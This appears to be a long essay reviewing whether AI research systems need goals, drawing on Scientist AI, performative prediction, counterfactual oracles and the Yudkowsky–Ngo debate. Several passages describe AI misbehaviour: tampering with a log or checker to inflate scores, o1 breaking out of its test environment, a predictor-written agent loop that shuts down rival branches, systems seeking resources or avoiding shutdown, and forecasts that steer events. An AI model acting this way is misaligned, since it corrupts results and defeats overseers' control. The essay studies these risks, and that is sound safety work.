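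The coin toss needs no goal, and a goal could even spoil the experiment. An experimenter who hoped that A controls B and picked the cells by hand might pick cells in which B was about to switch on anyway. Randomising works because it removes every other influence on the treatment, including the experimenter's hopes. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, trace the idea of randomising a treatment to the statistician Ronald Fisher in the 1930s.

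Eberhardt and colleagues also showed that finding every causal link among $N$ variables takes $N-1$ experiments in the worst case if each experiment randomises one variable, and about $\log_2 N+1$ if an experiment can randomise many at once. Randomising many at once reduces the number of experiments from seven to four for eight genes, and from 999 to ten for a thousand genes.

Suppose the eight genes are numbered from 000 to 111 in binary. The first experiment randomises every gene whose first digit is 1, the second does the same for the second digit, and the third for the third. Any two genes differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one of them and leaves the other alone. The fourth experiment is purely observational, which settles the pairs that the others tested in only one direction. The whole schedule can be written before the first experiment, and following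 it doesn't involve steering towards any outcome.

The timetable works only if the eight genes have no unmeasured common causes and don't affect each other in loops. It also assumes that these eight are the genes worth testing.

### How much would an experiment teach us?

When there are too many possible experiments to run, we need a way to rank them. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed one in 1956. Lindley, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, was interested in experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". His measure is now called expected information gain. For an experiment $e$ with possible results $y$, it is

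$$\mathrm{EIG}(e)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\theta\mid y,e)\big],$$

where $\theta$ is whatever we want to know and $H$ is our uncertainty about it. The measure compares our uncertainty now with our average uncertainty after seeing the result.

If we think the two theories about the genes are equally likely, our uncertainty is 1 bit. Watching another million cells has an expected gain of zero. Suppose instead that we randomise A in a single cell. The states will match with probability 0.8 if A controls B and 0.5 under the other theory, which averages to 0.65. A match would raise the probability that A controls B to 62%, and a mismatch would lower it to 29%. Our remaining uncertainty would average 0.93 bits, so the expected gain is 0.07 bits. Repeating the experiment in a hundred cells would bring the gain close to the full bit.

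The measure also explains why the chemist should start in the middle. If every threshold is equally likely, a test at 0.5 has an expected gain of 1 bit, while a test at 0.9 has an expected gain of only 0.47 bits, because we can already guess the result. But an unpredictable result isn't always informative. Tossing a fair coin has an expected gain of zero, since the chance of heads is the same under both theories about the genes.

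The ranking of experiments depends on the question, as does the value of evidence for a decision. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) mentions "nuisance parameters", unknown quantities that a model needs but the experimenter doesn't care to learn about. Someone has to specify which quantities those are. The gain also depends on how we score accuracy. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats the experimenter as a forecaster who may revise a forecast after seeing the result, and measures how much the expected score improves. The logarithmic score gives Lindley's measure, and a different proper score would give a different one. So a question and a standard of accuracy are enough to rank experiments, and neither includes a preference for a particular answer.

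### An experiment generator

Bengio and colleagues want to use information gain to let an AI system design experiments without being an agent. In their proposal, the system has a set of theories that could explain the data, each with a probability. A second network, the experiment generator, is more likely to propose experiments with a larger expected information gain.

Calculating the gain exactly would mean considering every theory and every result for each experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to estimate it. The training examples come from simulation:

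1. An early version of the generator proposes an experiment, such as randomising gene A in one cell.
2. The system picks a relevant theory at random, according to its probability. Suppose it picks "A controls B".
3. The system simulates a result on the assumption that this theory is true. Suppose the states match.
4. It compares the probability of that result under the chosen theory with its probability averaged over all the theories. Here the comparison is $\log_2(0.8/0.65)$, or 0.30 bits, and this number is what the estimator learns to predict.

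A mismatch under the same theory would give −0.81 bits. Under the theory that B controls A, a match gives −0.38 and a mismatch gives 0.51. The four numbers, weighted by how often each case comes up, average 0.07 bits, which is the expected gain we calculated directly. The estimator can therefore learn the gain from single simulated results, and its estimates can then train the generator.

A guardrail checks the proposed experiments for danger before any are run, because information gain doesn't measure harm. For example, deliberately infecting volunteers might well teach us more about a disease than treating people who already have it. Humans then run or simulate the experiments that pass, and the results are added to the data.

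The calculation is only as good as the list of theories. Suppose that a third gene controls both A and B, but the list doesn't include this possibility. When the experimenter randomises A, the states will match half the time, as "B controls A" predicts. The system will become nearly certain of this false theory and record a gain of close to one bit.

### Is learning as much as possible a goal?

Levine describes active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent values information directly. The agent scores each policy by how closely its observations are likely to match the ones it would like, and by how much they are likely to teach it. Levine calls the second "a preference of a second kind", because it concerns what the agent learns and not what happens in the world. It also differs from a preference for accurate predictions. An agent that only wanted to avoid surprises would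 do best in a dark, quiet room, where an agent that wanted to learn would soon have nothing left to learn.

Whether this preference is a goal in the strict sense depends on how the system uses it. Suppose a laboratory announces that from now on it will run the experiment at the bottom of the system's list instead of the top. A system that only reports expected gains will produce the same list as before, but one that steers towards less uncertainty will reverse the list so that the laboratory still runs the most informative experiment.

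The generator should behave like the first kind of system if its training uses only simulated results, because the laboratory's reaction never affects its score. That could change if developers scored it by how much uncertainty fell after the laboratory received its real proposals. Training would then favour proposals that the staff find persuasive, because a proposal can reduce uncertainty only if the staff run the experiment.

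A system that runs its own experiments and plans ahead to learn as much as possible has a goal. It tries to reduce the uncertainty in its records, which is an outcome in the world, and it would act differently if its actions stopped producing that outcome. It would also have reasons to do things nobody asked for, such as acquiring more laboratory time and computing power or avoiding being switched off, because these would let it learn more.

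An AI that designs experiments in the real world might also interfere with its instruments. Bengio and colleagues warn that such an AI could tamper with "the sources of information gain". Suppose a program calculates the gain from a log file without checking that the log is accurate. An agent could edit the file so that A and B always match, and the program would record a large gain although nobody had learned anything.

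They propose excluding such hacking from what counts as an experiment, and having the system reason about an imaginary world that doesn't include its own computations. They say this would ensure that it doesn't plan to alter its own code or its surroundings in unintended ways, but that claim seems too strong. The first measure requires someone to describe what counts as hacking, and the second doesn't stop an ordinary experiment from using up a hospital's entire supply of a drug.

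How far ahead the system looks also affects what it recommends. Buying a microscope provides no immediate information, so a system that ranks only the next experiment would not recommend it. But such a system can also miss useful experiments. Suppose two sealed envelopes each contain a red or a blue card, chosen by coin toss, and the question is whether the colours match. Opening either envelope alone has an expected gain of zero, so a one-step ranking would recommend neither, although opening both settles the question. A system can avoid this mistake by ranking sequences of experiments, but if those sequences include ways of getting equipment, it will start to recommend them too. Such a recommendation is much safer on a list that people read than in the plans of a system that can place the order itself.

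### Learning to experiment from records

A system could also learn how to investigate by imitating others, without any reward for finding things out. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, tested this with a network that learned only to predict an expert program's recorded actions. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with new causal links between them. The expert changed each variable in turn and observed the effects. It then received a target, such as making E as high as possible, and worked out which variable to change.

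In the training records, changing D never affected E. The researchers then tested the network in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E, and let it run its own experiments. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to several simpler ones, including some that relied on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to test each of those five once and ignore the others, even for combinations that were not in the records.

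In the first half of the task, the network explored by following a fixed routine, which doesn't require a goal. In the second half, it picked whichever variable its experiments had shown to be effective, so it seemed to steer towards a high value of E. Nobody had rewarded it for doing so. Imitating an expert who pursued goals was apparently enough for it to learn to pursue them too.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a base model, on a game in which it had to discover whether colour, shape or texture mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples, and one of the three features didn't matter in any of them. Chinchilla could still discover when that feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Internet text contains many reports of experiments, along with explanations, and the researchers point out that data from an experiment don't become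 observational when we read about them in a scientific paper.

These were small, tidy problems, and the researchers expected active training to produce more robust strategies. Developers have since used such training much more, so Chinchilla is a poor guide to current models. The later block-measuring tests by Everitt and colleagues also showed that a model can know how to investigate and still not investigate enough.

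### Do people need goals to have ideas?

Ranking experiments requires a list of theories and a list of experiments, and goals may help people extend those lists. Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2024), in *In praise of folly*, point out that people often pursue goals that seem to have no practical use and that yield little information. They suggest that even foolish or unachievable goals are valuable because they structure thinking. For example, the alchemist Hennig Brand discovered phosphorus in 1669 while looking for a way to make gold. That goal suggested materials and methods, and gave him a way to tell that each attempt had failed. A goal as general as learning something would have given him little idea what to try.

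Children's play is also hard to explain as a search for information. *Not Playing by the Rules* reports experiments in which children at play put needless effort into reaching easy targets by taking harder routes. The paper suggests that they may enjoy choosing the extra effort for themselves, since few children would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun.

This is evidence that goals help people to think, but it doesn't show that every investigator needs them. According to Chu and colleagues, the useful part of a goal is the structure it contains, and people can pass on the resulting ideas and plans without the original motive. A chemist can ask "what would someone try if they wanted to make gold?" without wanting gold. We could ask a language model the same question, and its answer might suggest new experiments whether or not the model steers towards any outcome.

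Running those experiments does require small goals, such as getting the sample into the machine and trying again if it spills. *Reaching Into the Unknown* argues that even people who explore without an overall aim have smaller goals, such as reaching for an object, and may discover larger ones along the way. In the design that Bengio and colleagues propose, the laboratory staff have the small goals needed to run the experiments.

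## Does solving hard research problems require pursuing goals?

A fixed rule can pick the next experiment, but a long research problem also involves dead ends, changes of plan and unexpected results. Several writers argue that a system can't handle these unless it steers towards a solution, which would give it a goal in the strict sense. How much this matters for safety depends partly on whether the solution can exist entirely inside a computer, as a proof can, or requires changing the outside world, as curing a patient does.

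### Choosing what to compute

Karnofsky hoped that AI systems would calculate and advise while people acted on the advice. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that we should expect such tools to lose out to agents, partly for economic reasons. If human checks take half the time of each decision at a trading firm, better software can at most double the firm's speed, so the firm has a strong incentive to take people out of the process.

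The other reason is that agents should be better at working things out. A classifier that trains on 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat may learn to answer "dog" every time, while one that can request more photographs of cats will do better. Gwern finds similar choices at nearly every level of a neural network. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely and how long to keep computing, and other programs can choose its training examples and its design.

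Choosing one's own actions matters most when successes are rare. Suppose a robot arm has to make eight movements to pick up a cup, with ten options for each movement, and only one sequence works. A million random attempts have about a 1% chance of including a success, so a system that only studies records of those attempts will probably never see the cup lifted. An agent that can tell after each movement whether it chose correctly needs at most 80 tries. But an agent that gets no feedback until it has lifted the cup is hardly better off than the system with the records.

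Gwern also uses the Go program AlphaGo as an example. It first learned to predict moves in records of human games, then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from the records. Records of experts are also limited because experts avoid the worst mistakes, so a system that learns only from these records may not learn how to respond after making one.

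There is also a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, which makes it a tool, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool. Gwern notes that this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof compares the best possible systems, not two systems built on the same budget, and Gwern acknowledges that an agent's extra flexibility can use up data and computing power.

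Many of these examples don't involve a goal in the strict sense. A trained network that focuses on one corner of an image follows a rule fixed during training. A program that tests network designs and keeps the most accurate one does steer towards an outcome, since it would keep a different design if that one were more accurate. But it can only improve accuracy by choosing a design, not by other means such as ordering more chips. Gwern makes a good case that steering helps a system learn, but the outcome it steers towards can be very narrow.

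### From proofs to the world

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether an AI could make dramatic progress in mathematics without endangering everyone. Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how closely such intellectual work is tied to pursuing outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky's side can be laid out in five steps:

1. Hard problems have too many possible solutions to check one by one, and solving them means solving many smaller problems.
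2. A system therefore has to search for steps that lead to a high-scoring result.
3. Training tends to find general ways of searching, which work on many of the smaller problems, before it finds a separate trick for each.
4. A general way of searching also works on other subjects, including people and machines.
5. A system that is good enough at hard problems is therefore close to one that can steer the world, and may become one.

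Splitting a problem into smaller ones can make search much faster. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and there are 30 possible moves at each step, which makes about $3.5\times10^{29}$ sequences. If a trained network can narrow each step to two plausible moves, about a million sequences remain. If it can also guess a statement that the proof reaches halfway, it can search for each half separately and needs to check only $2\times2^{10}$, or 2,048, sequences. Yudkowsky points out that human mathematicians also prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. A program that searches like this has a goal, because it would choose different steps if the rules of inference were different, but that goal is just a finished proof.

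It is harder to judge whether skill at finding proofs would carry over to dealing with people and machines. Yudkowsky compares the two skills to driving red cars and driving blue cars, because nobody could build a system that excelled at one but lacked the basic ability to do the other. He thinks people underestimate the overlap because they don't know what the skills share. Ngo replies that ignorance can bias us the other way, since we tend to lump abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agrees that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. We can't infer the size of the overlap from either bias.

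Yudkowsky also made a considerable exception for mathematics. He thought a system could plausibly prove theorems somewhat beyond human reach by combining a huge number of memorised, shallow patterns with a deep search, without becoming an agent in any dangerous sense. Science seemed more dangerous to him because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and often search for experiments to distinguish between them. He placed a system that only analyses data from a particle collider, and did not build or run the collider, somewhere between the two.

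### Ngo's replies

Ngo was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent system would need these general patterns, but he expected AIs to become very good at understanding the world well before they became very good at seeking power. Evolution shaped people to survive and compete, and hardly to do science, whereas developers can train an AI on science directly. He also took the language model GPT-3 as some evidence that reasoning can come without much agency. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 had mostly memorised shallow patterns, and he doubted that enlarging such models alone would lead to general intelligence.

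*Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* adds that AIs have solved several "grand challenges", including chess, with much less generality than people expected. This is a fair point about past predictions, but chess is a closed game with known rules, unlike most research problems.

Ngo suggested that training could also limit how long an AI pursues a goal. An AI trained on experiments that last hours or days might lose track of a longer plan after a week. That would protect us only until developers trained it on longer tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies have good business reasons to make AIs more agentic, and that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. This is evidence that a problem-solver may act outside its assigned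 task to finish the job. A system that can only submit proofs to a checker has much less opportunity to do that.

Ngo then described a planner that writes a plan for achieving a given goal in a given situation, even a hypothetical one. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea is coherent and that such a planner might be somewhat safer. But he doubted that training would reliably produce one, and pointed out that it would write dangerous plans, without any internal change, if someone described the real world to it as the hypothetical situation. He made the same point with a malfunctioning time machine, which has no mind but could still be dangerous because it emits whatever will lead to the most paperclips.

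The planner has no goal in the strict sense if it would write the same plan for a reader who would never use it. So Ngo seems right that a system can search through ideas without preferences about the world, and Yudkowsky seems right that the resulting plan can still be dangerous.

### Dividing up the work

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes that AI could do research as a collection of services, each with a limited task. To design an engine, for example, one service would turn the client's wishes into a technical specification. Others would propose designs, simulate them and score the results, repeating these steps until a design was good enough. None of these services has the task of optimising the state of the world. Drexler compares them to a translation system, which can draw on deep knowledge of chemistry and psychology but uses it only to translate.

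Drexler applies this to medicine. A well-known worry is that a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments, because the instruction doesn't rule that out. He replies that medical research consists of very different jobs, such as developing techniques, modelling cells and comparing proposals, and that developers are unlikely to train one system to do them all as a single task. People would oversee spending and experiments on patients, as the law often already requires.

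A service that gives advice could still learn to manipulate whoever reads it. Drexler proposes scoring advice by how well things would go *if* someone followed it. Suppose treatment A would save ten lives and treatment B eight, but a committee has a 50% chance of accepting A and a 90% chance of accepting B. An adviser scored on lives saved would save 5 lives on average by recommending A and 7.2 by recommending B. It could do better than either by exaggerating the case for A until the committee was sure to accept it. Under Drexler's scoring, the adviser recommends A and gains nothing by exaggerating. In practice, developers see the result only when someone takes the advice, so they would have to estimate the score in all other cases. Drexler also warns that competition for users may favour appealing advice over good advice.

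When an experiment fails, someone or something still has to decide whether to repeat it, redesign it or give up on the hypothesis. Drexler expects AI to automate management as well, and a manager that keeps reallocating money and equipment until the problem is solved does seem to be pursuing a goal. Giving it a fixed budget and a deadline would leave it with much less reason to seek power. Drexler therefore makes a strong case that research doesn't need a system with open-ended goals, but a weaker case that research needs no goals at all.

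Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed in ways he hadn't anticipated. His judgment now seems only partly right. Developers combine models with many separate tools, but the same general model often does the planning, coding and criticism.

### When the answer is an agent

A system without goals can also produce something that has them. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, Veedrac imagines a very capable text predictor with no memory, no desires and only about ten seconds' worth of thought at a time. When a user asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs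 the code.

In the story, the user reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the user had run it. Some copies of the model notice that the effort is badly coordinated and write code to improve it. They add error handling and a shared database, and eventually one branch shuts down the others. Even in this version, the model doesn't want paperclips. It wrote the program because the program was a good answer to the question.

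*Tools want to become agents* similarly argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, the best plan may be to use the tool as an agent, since the tool is one of those resources.

These arguments show that a model without wants can still produce unsafe outputs, but they don't show that a predictor would write such a program. A model trained to predict human text should give the sort of answer people write, and Veedrac concedes that nothing in training selected for answers that much better. A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* also objects that agency and optimisation power are not independent under any reasonable definition of the two.

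However, the part of the story that needed a reckless user is now ordinary. Developers deliberately build loops in which a research agent runs the code it writes. Part of such a system's goal may be in the prompt and the loop, not in the model's weights.

### What AI systems have found so far

AI systems that have contributed to research range from pure predictors to agents. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is at the predictor end. It learned from protein shapes that laboratories had already measured, and it predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Biologists had worked on this problem for decades. AlphaFold would give the same prediction if nobody planned to use it, so it is good evidence that a system can solve a hard scientific problem without a goal in the strict sense. But the question was already clear, and there was plenty of data and a way to check the answers.

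DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, combines a language model with a search. The model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator written by people scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice. The loop as a whole optimizes for a high score, but it can act only by proposing programs, and the language model doesn't need goals of its own.

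In reasoning models, much of the search happens in the text the model writes before answering. The model can try an approach, find an error and start again. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which rewards whatever kind of search leads to correct answers. This is closer to what Yudkowsky described, because no programmer specifies the search.

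In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI cautions that results without such proofs could contain errors. If the checked results turn out to be interesting mathematics, they support Ngo's expectation that AIs could go a long way in mathematics before becoming dangerous. Yudkowsky's exception for theorem-proving also allows for this, so the manuscripts don't settle his disagreement with Ngo.

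AI's contribution to a discovery in biology is less clear. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic said its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, people had chosen the problem and done much of the searching before Claude was involved.

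The most open-ended test had the weakest results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who or what judged the result | Where the search took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | Comparison with measured structures | Mostly in training |
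| AlphaEvolve | Its users | An evaluator that people wrote | In a loop around the model |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Mathematicians, for the famous problems | Lean, for many of them | In an unreleased system |
| The enzyme system | The Copenhagen group, by its account | The credit is in dispute | Partly in the group's own research |
| Kirgis and colleagues' agents | The papers' authors | The same authors | In code that the agents wrote and ran |

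We can't tell from this record whether goals were necessary. In most of these cases people supplied the problem, the standard of success, or both, so the systems may have succeeded without goals because people had already done the work that requires goals. Developers also use agents for open-ended work, so we should expect open-ended discoveries to come from agents even if another design could have made them.

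The failures are just as hard to interpret. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested may have lacked the judgement to tell a convincing result from an unconvincing one, and a stronger goal wouldn't fix that.

Researchers could learn more from a controlled comparison that gives the same model the same problems and computing budget in two arrangements. In the first, the model would only propose steps, and a fixed program would choose among them. In the second, the model would run the whole project. If the model solved as many problems in the first arrangement, it wouldn't have needed to direct the research. Researchers could also leave the checking program open to tampering in an isolated copy of the task. A model that altered the checker would be pursuing a high score rather than a solution.

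## Can a predictor be trained without acquiring goals?

One way to keep an AI system from pursuing the wrong goal is to build one without goals. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which is meant to be such a system. It is a predictor, meaning that it outputs only a probability for each possible answer to a question. Nobody would train it to steer towards an outcome in the world, but it might still learn to.

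### The Scientist AI design

The design has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a probability based on how simple it is and how well it explains the data. An inference machine then computes answers to questions by averaging over the theories, weighting each by its probability. Suppose the world model gives 60% to a theory that a drug works for 90% of patients, and 40% to a theory that it works for 20%. The chance that the drug works for a new patient is then $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.2$, or 62%.

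There are far too many theories to average exactly, so a neural network estimates the average. Every question still has one correct answer, given the data and the starting probabilities of the theories. A perfect inference machine therefore could not choose an answer for its effects. A real one will make errors and may miss a good theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest showing it every theory scientists have already proposed, so that it at least considers those.

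The inference machine also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next. It learns from a fixed set of data and never acts in the world to see what happens.

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances (the actions available to a system), and goal-directedness (a preference that breaks a symmetry between outcomes). Their design keeps the intelligence and limits the affordances to giving probabilities, and they aim to remove goal-directedness. They argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI.

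Reducing affordances may achieve less than it seems to. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, is given as an example of someone with no affordances. But many people with this condition can answer questions by blinking, and one of them could change the world if a government followed their answers. The safety of the design therefore depends mostly on removing goal-directedness.

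### Treating text as evidence

Bengio is the scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing the Scientist AI. He told 80,000 Hours that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety". Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a formal argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call a predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, as long as those answers depend only on its data, starting assumptions and computing power, and not on what the answers would bring about.

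The first step, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization, is to change the training data. A base model learns to continue a letter asking for money, while the Scientist AI would receive a record that a particular person wrote such a letter on a particular date. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations enter the data as facts, and almost everything else enters as a claim that somebody made.

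The predictor then has to explain why the person made the claim, and it must always consider the possibility that the claim is true. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a herb cures malaria. People would recommend the herb online with probability 0.6 if it worked, and with probability 0.5 if it didn't, because the myth is popular. Reading one recommendation should then raise the chance that the herb works only to

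$$\frac{0.6\times0.1}{0.6\times0.1+0.5\times0.9}\approx12\%.$$

The predictor treats wants as evidence in the same way. If the begging letter says "I must have the money by Friday", the writer may need the money or may be lying. In either case, training doesn't reward the predictor for begging. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) considers what would happen if people flooded the internet with the words "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model would become more likely to repeat them, while a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who wrote them.

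This works only if factual questions mean the same thing for the predictor as they do for us. "The herb cures malaria" could come to mean "well-informed people say that the herb cures malaria", which would explain most of the data nearly as well. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the intended meaning because a single fact can explain many claims, translations and measurements at once, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments should test. It is plausible for blood pressure, which people measure constantly, but less so for the motives of a dead politician. An experimenter could test it by including measurements in the data that contradict a popular belief, leaving out all the text that interprets them, and then asking about the belief as a factual question. If the predictor confidently repeated the belief, it would probably be reporting what people say.

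Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a system to reveal what it has learned when people can't easily check the answer. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) claimed that a Scientist AI might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in their 2026 argument, where they acknowledge that a network could contain beliefs that are never expressed in words, and even a hidden process that steers its answers.

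### A forecast that causes a bank run

The second step is never to reward the predictor for the effects of its predictions, a requirement that Bengio and colleagues call consequence-invariance. It matters because publishing a forecast can change the chance of the event, an effect known as performative prediction.

Suppose a famous forecaster publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the forecast is 50% or lower, most customers stay calm and a run happens 30% of the time. If the forecast is higher, customers rush to withdraw their money and a run happens 95% of the time. The forecaster could publish 30% or 95%, and either would be accurate once people had read it. But their expected squared errors are very different:

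$$0.3\times0.7=0.21\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.95\times0.05=0.0475.$$

Suppose a developer tries two versions of a forecasting program on 100 banks each. When the first version announces a 30% chance of a run at each bank, about 30 runs occur. When the second announces 95%, about 95 occur. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the developer keeps the second because its error is smaller. That version causes about 65 more bank runs, though neither the developer nor the program had the goal of causing any.

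If developers repeated this selection across many kinds of event, they would favour programs that make the world easier to predict. A program that learned to do this in general, and changed its forecasts whenever different ones would make the world more predictable, would have a goal in the strict sense. Abram Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) explores this worry about a machine built only to predict.

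The pressure can also favour forecasts that are wrong. Suppose that publishing a forecast $q$ makes the chance of an event $0.3+0.5q$. The only accurate forecast is 60%, which has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 80% and has an expected squared error of 0.20. This error is the Brier score, which is proper when forecasts don't affect the event, but not in this case.

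In *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues showed that the best-scoring forecast generally differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is public. For yes-or-no events, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as we like to an accurate one, if the forecaster's influence is limited. They also proved that no scoring rule can do this when there are more than two possible outcomes. In their simulations of a simple case, the errors were often larger than 5 to 10 percentage points.

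Training on fixed past data doesn't create this pressure. The bank runs in the records have already happened, so no forecast can change them. If 30% of the banks in the records had runs, the predictor scores best by answering 30%.

Retraining can still lead to forecasts that cause runs. Suppose the developer publishes the 30% forecast for ten banks, trains a new version on those ten results alone, and keeps repeating the process. In each round, there is about a 5% chance that six or more of the banks have runs. The next version will then announce at least 60%, and a forecast that high causes a run 95% of the time. The chance that the following round brings the forecast back to 50% or lower is less than one in 10,000. The forecasts will therefore tend to get stuck near 95%, even though no version was rewarded for causing runs.

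Bengio and colleagues let developers add the results of past forecasts to later datasets, so to avoid this problem they require the predictor to treat a published forecast as an action that can have effects. If the records show which forecast each bank received, the predictor can learn that high forecasts caused the extra runs. To help it learn this, they suggest setting up small cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

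### Which accurate forecast should it publish?

A predictor that understands its own influence can answer the question "if we published a 30% forecast, what would the chance of a run be?" It can then answer the same question for every other forecast. A forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q=Q(\text{run}\mid\text{we publish }q),$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's answer. Both 30% and 95% pass this test. Each of these questions has one correct answer, but the question of what to publish does not. Honesty therefore doesn't prevent the bank run, because both forecasts are honest.

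Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between consistent forecasts to a scaffold, which is separate code around the predictor. The scaffold could, for example, pick the forecast that causes less harm. They put any agency the system needs, including for creative thought, in this code so that people can read and audit it.

The scaffold also uses the predictor as a guardrail. It compares the chance of harm if an answer is published with the chance if it is withheld. It measures both in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. If the chance of a run is 30% without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 95% would raise it to 95%, the log-odds would rise from −0.85 to 2.94, an increase of 3.79. If the designers set the limit on the increase at 1, the code would block that forecast but allow a forecast of 30%, which would leave the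 log-odds unchanged.

Fornasiere and colleagues mention the rule of publishing whichever consistent forecast is least certain, regardless of the consequences. For this bank, that forecast is 30%, because 95% is close to certain. At another bank, the chance of a run might be 5% if customers are calm and 60% if they are worried. The less certain forecast would then be 60%, so following the rule would make a run more likely. It seems better to choose the forecast that leads to less harm, as the 2026 design allows, but then someone has to decide what counts as harm.

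Some situations have no consistent forecast. Suppose drivers avoid a road when the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and a jam then happens 20% of the time. When the forecast is lower, they use the road and a jam happens 80% of the time. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 30 percentage points. The scaffold can publish the least inconsistent forecast or publish nothing.

An older approach is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the answer. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a "counterfactual oracle", an AI that only answers questions and is scored only when its answer is erased before anyone sees it, which happens occasionally. The oracle then can't improve its score by influencing its readers. For the first bank, its best answer is 30%, the chance of a run when there is no forecast. The 2025 Scientist AI design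 serves the same purpose by using an imaginary world that leaves out the system's own computations. Armstrong and O'Rorke also described an oracle that must choose from a short list of answers, which limits how much it can influence anyone.

### Could a goal appear anyway?

The coin agent learned to pursue something that its training hadn't scored, so removing a reward for steering doesn't guarantee that a predictor won't steer. But training did reward the coin agent for steering and only left open where it should go, whereas training on fixed data doesn't reward a predictor for steering at all. Still, a predictor that models people has to model planning, and we can't rule out that it will use this ability for something other than prediction.

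A predictor can also steer events while making only accurate forecasts. Bengio and colleagues describe a counter that moves one step left or right along a line. If the predictor forecasts any probability between 25% and 75% that the counter will move right, that becomes the actual probability. The predictor could answer 75% whenever the counter is left of 10 and 25% whenever it is right of 10. The counter would end up hovering around 10, and no test of accuracy could detect the steering because every forecast would be accurate.

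The formal version of consequence-invariance addresses cases like this by requiring training to treat two predictors alike if they differ only by swapping equally likely futures. Here we can swap left and right, starting from zero. A predictor that respects this symmetry must pull the counter towards −10 on one side as strongly as towards 10 on the other, so it can't bring the counter to 10 from every position. It could still bring the counter to zero, as Bengio and colleagues point out, because swapping left and right leaves zero unchanged. They require only the training process to be symmetric, since a partly trained predictor will usually have some asymmetric errors.

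Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the predictor is safe at the start and end of training. It starts as a random network, which is very unlikely to have a coherent goal, and its target is to give the exact answer to every question, and those answers aren't chosen for their effects. The concern is what happens in between, and the main theorem of the 2026 argument covers every step of training.

The theorem concerns one harmful event that the designers specify. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a chosen limit, compared with a system that never answers. Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact ones. They then define two numbers:

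- $R$ is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band, among randomly initialised networks.
- $C$ is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within any band.

The theorem says that at every step of training,

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\le C\times R.$$

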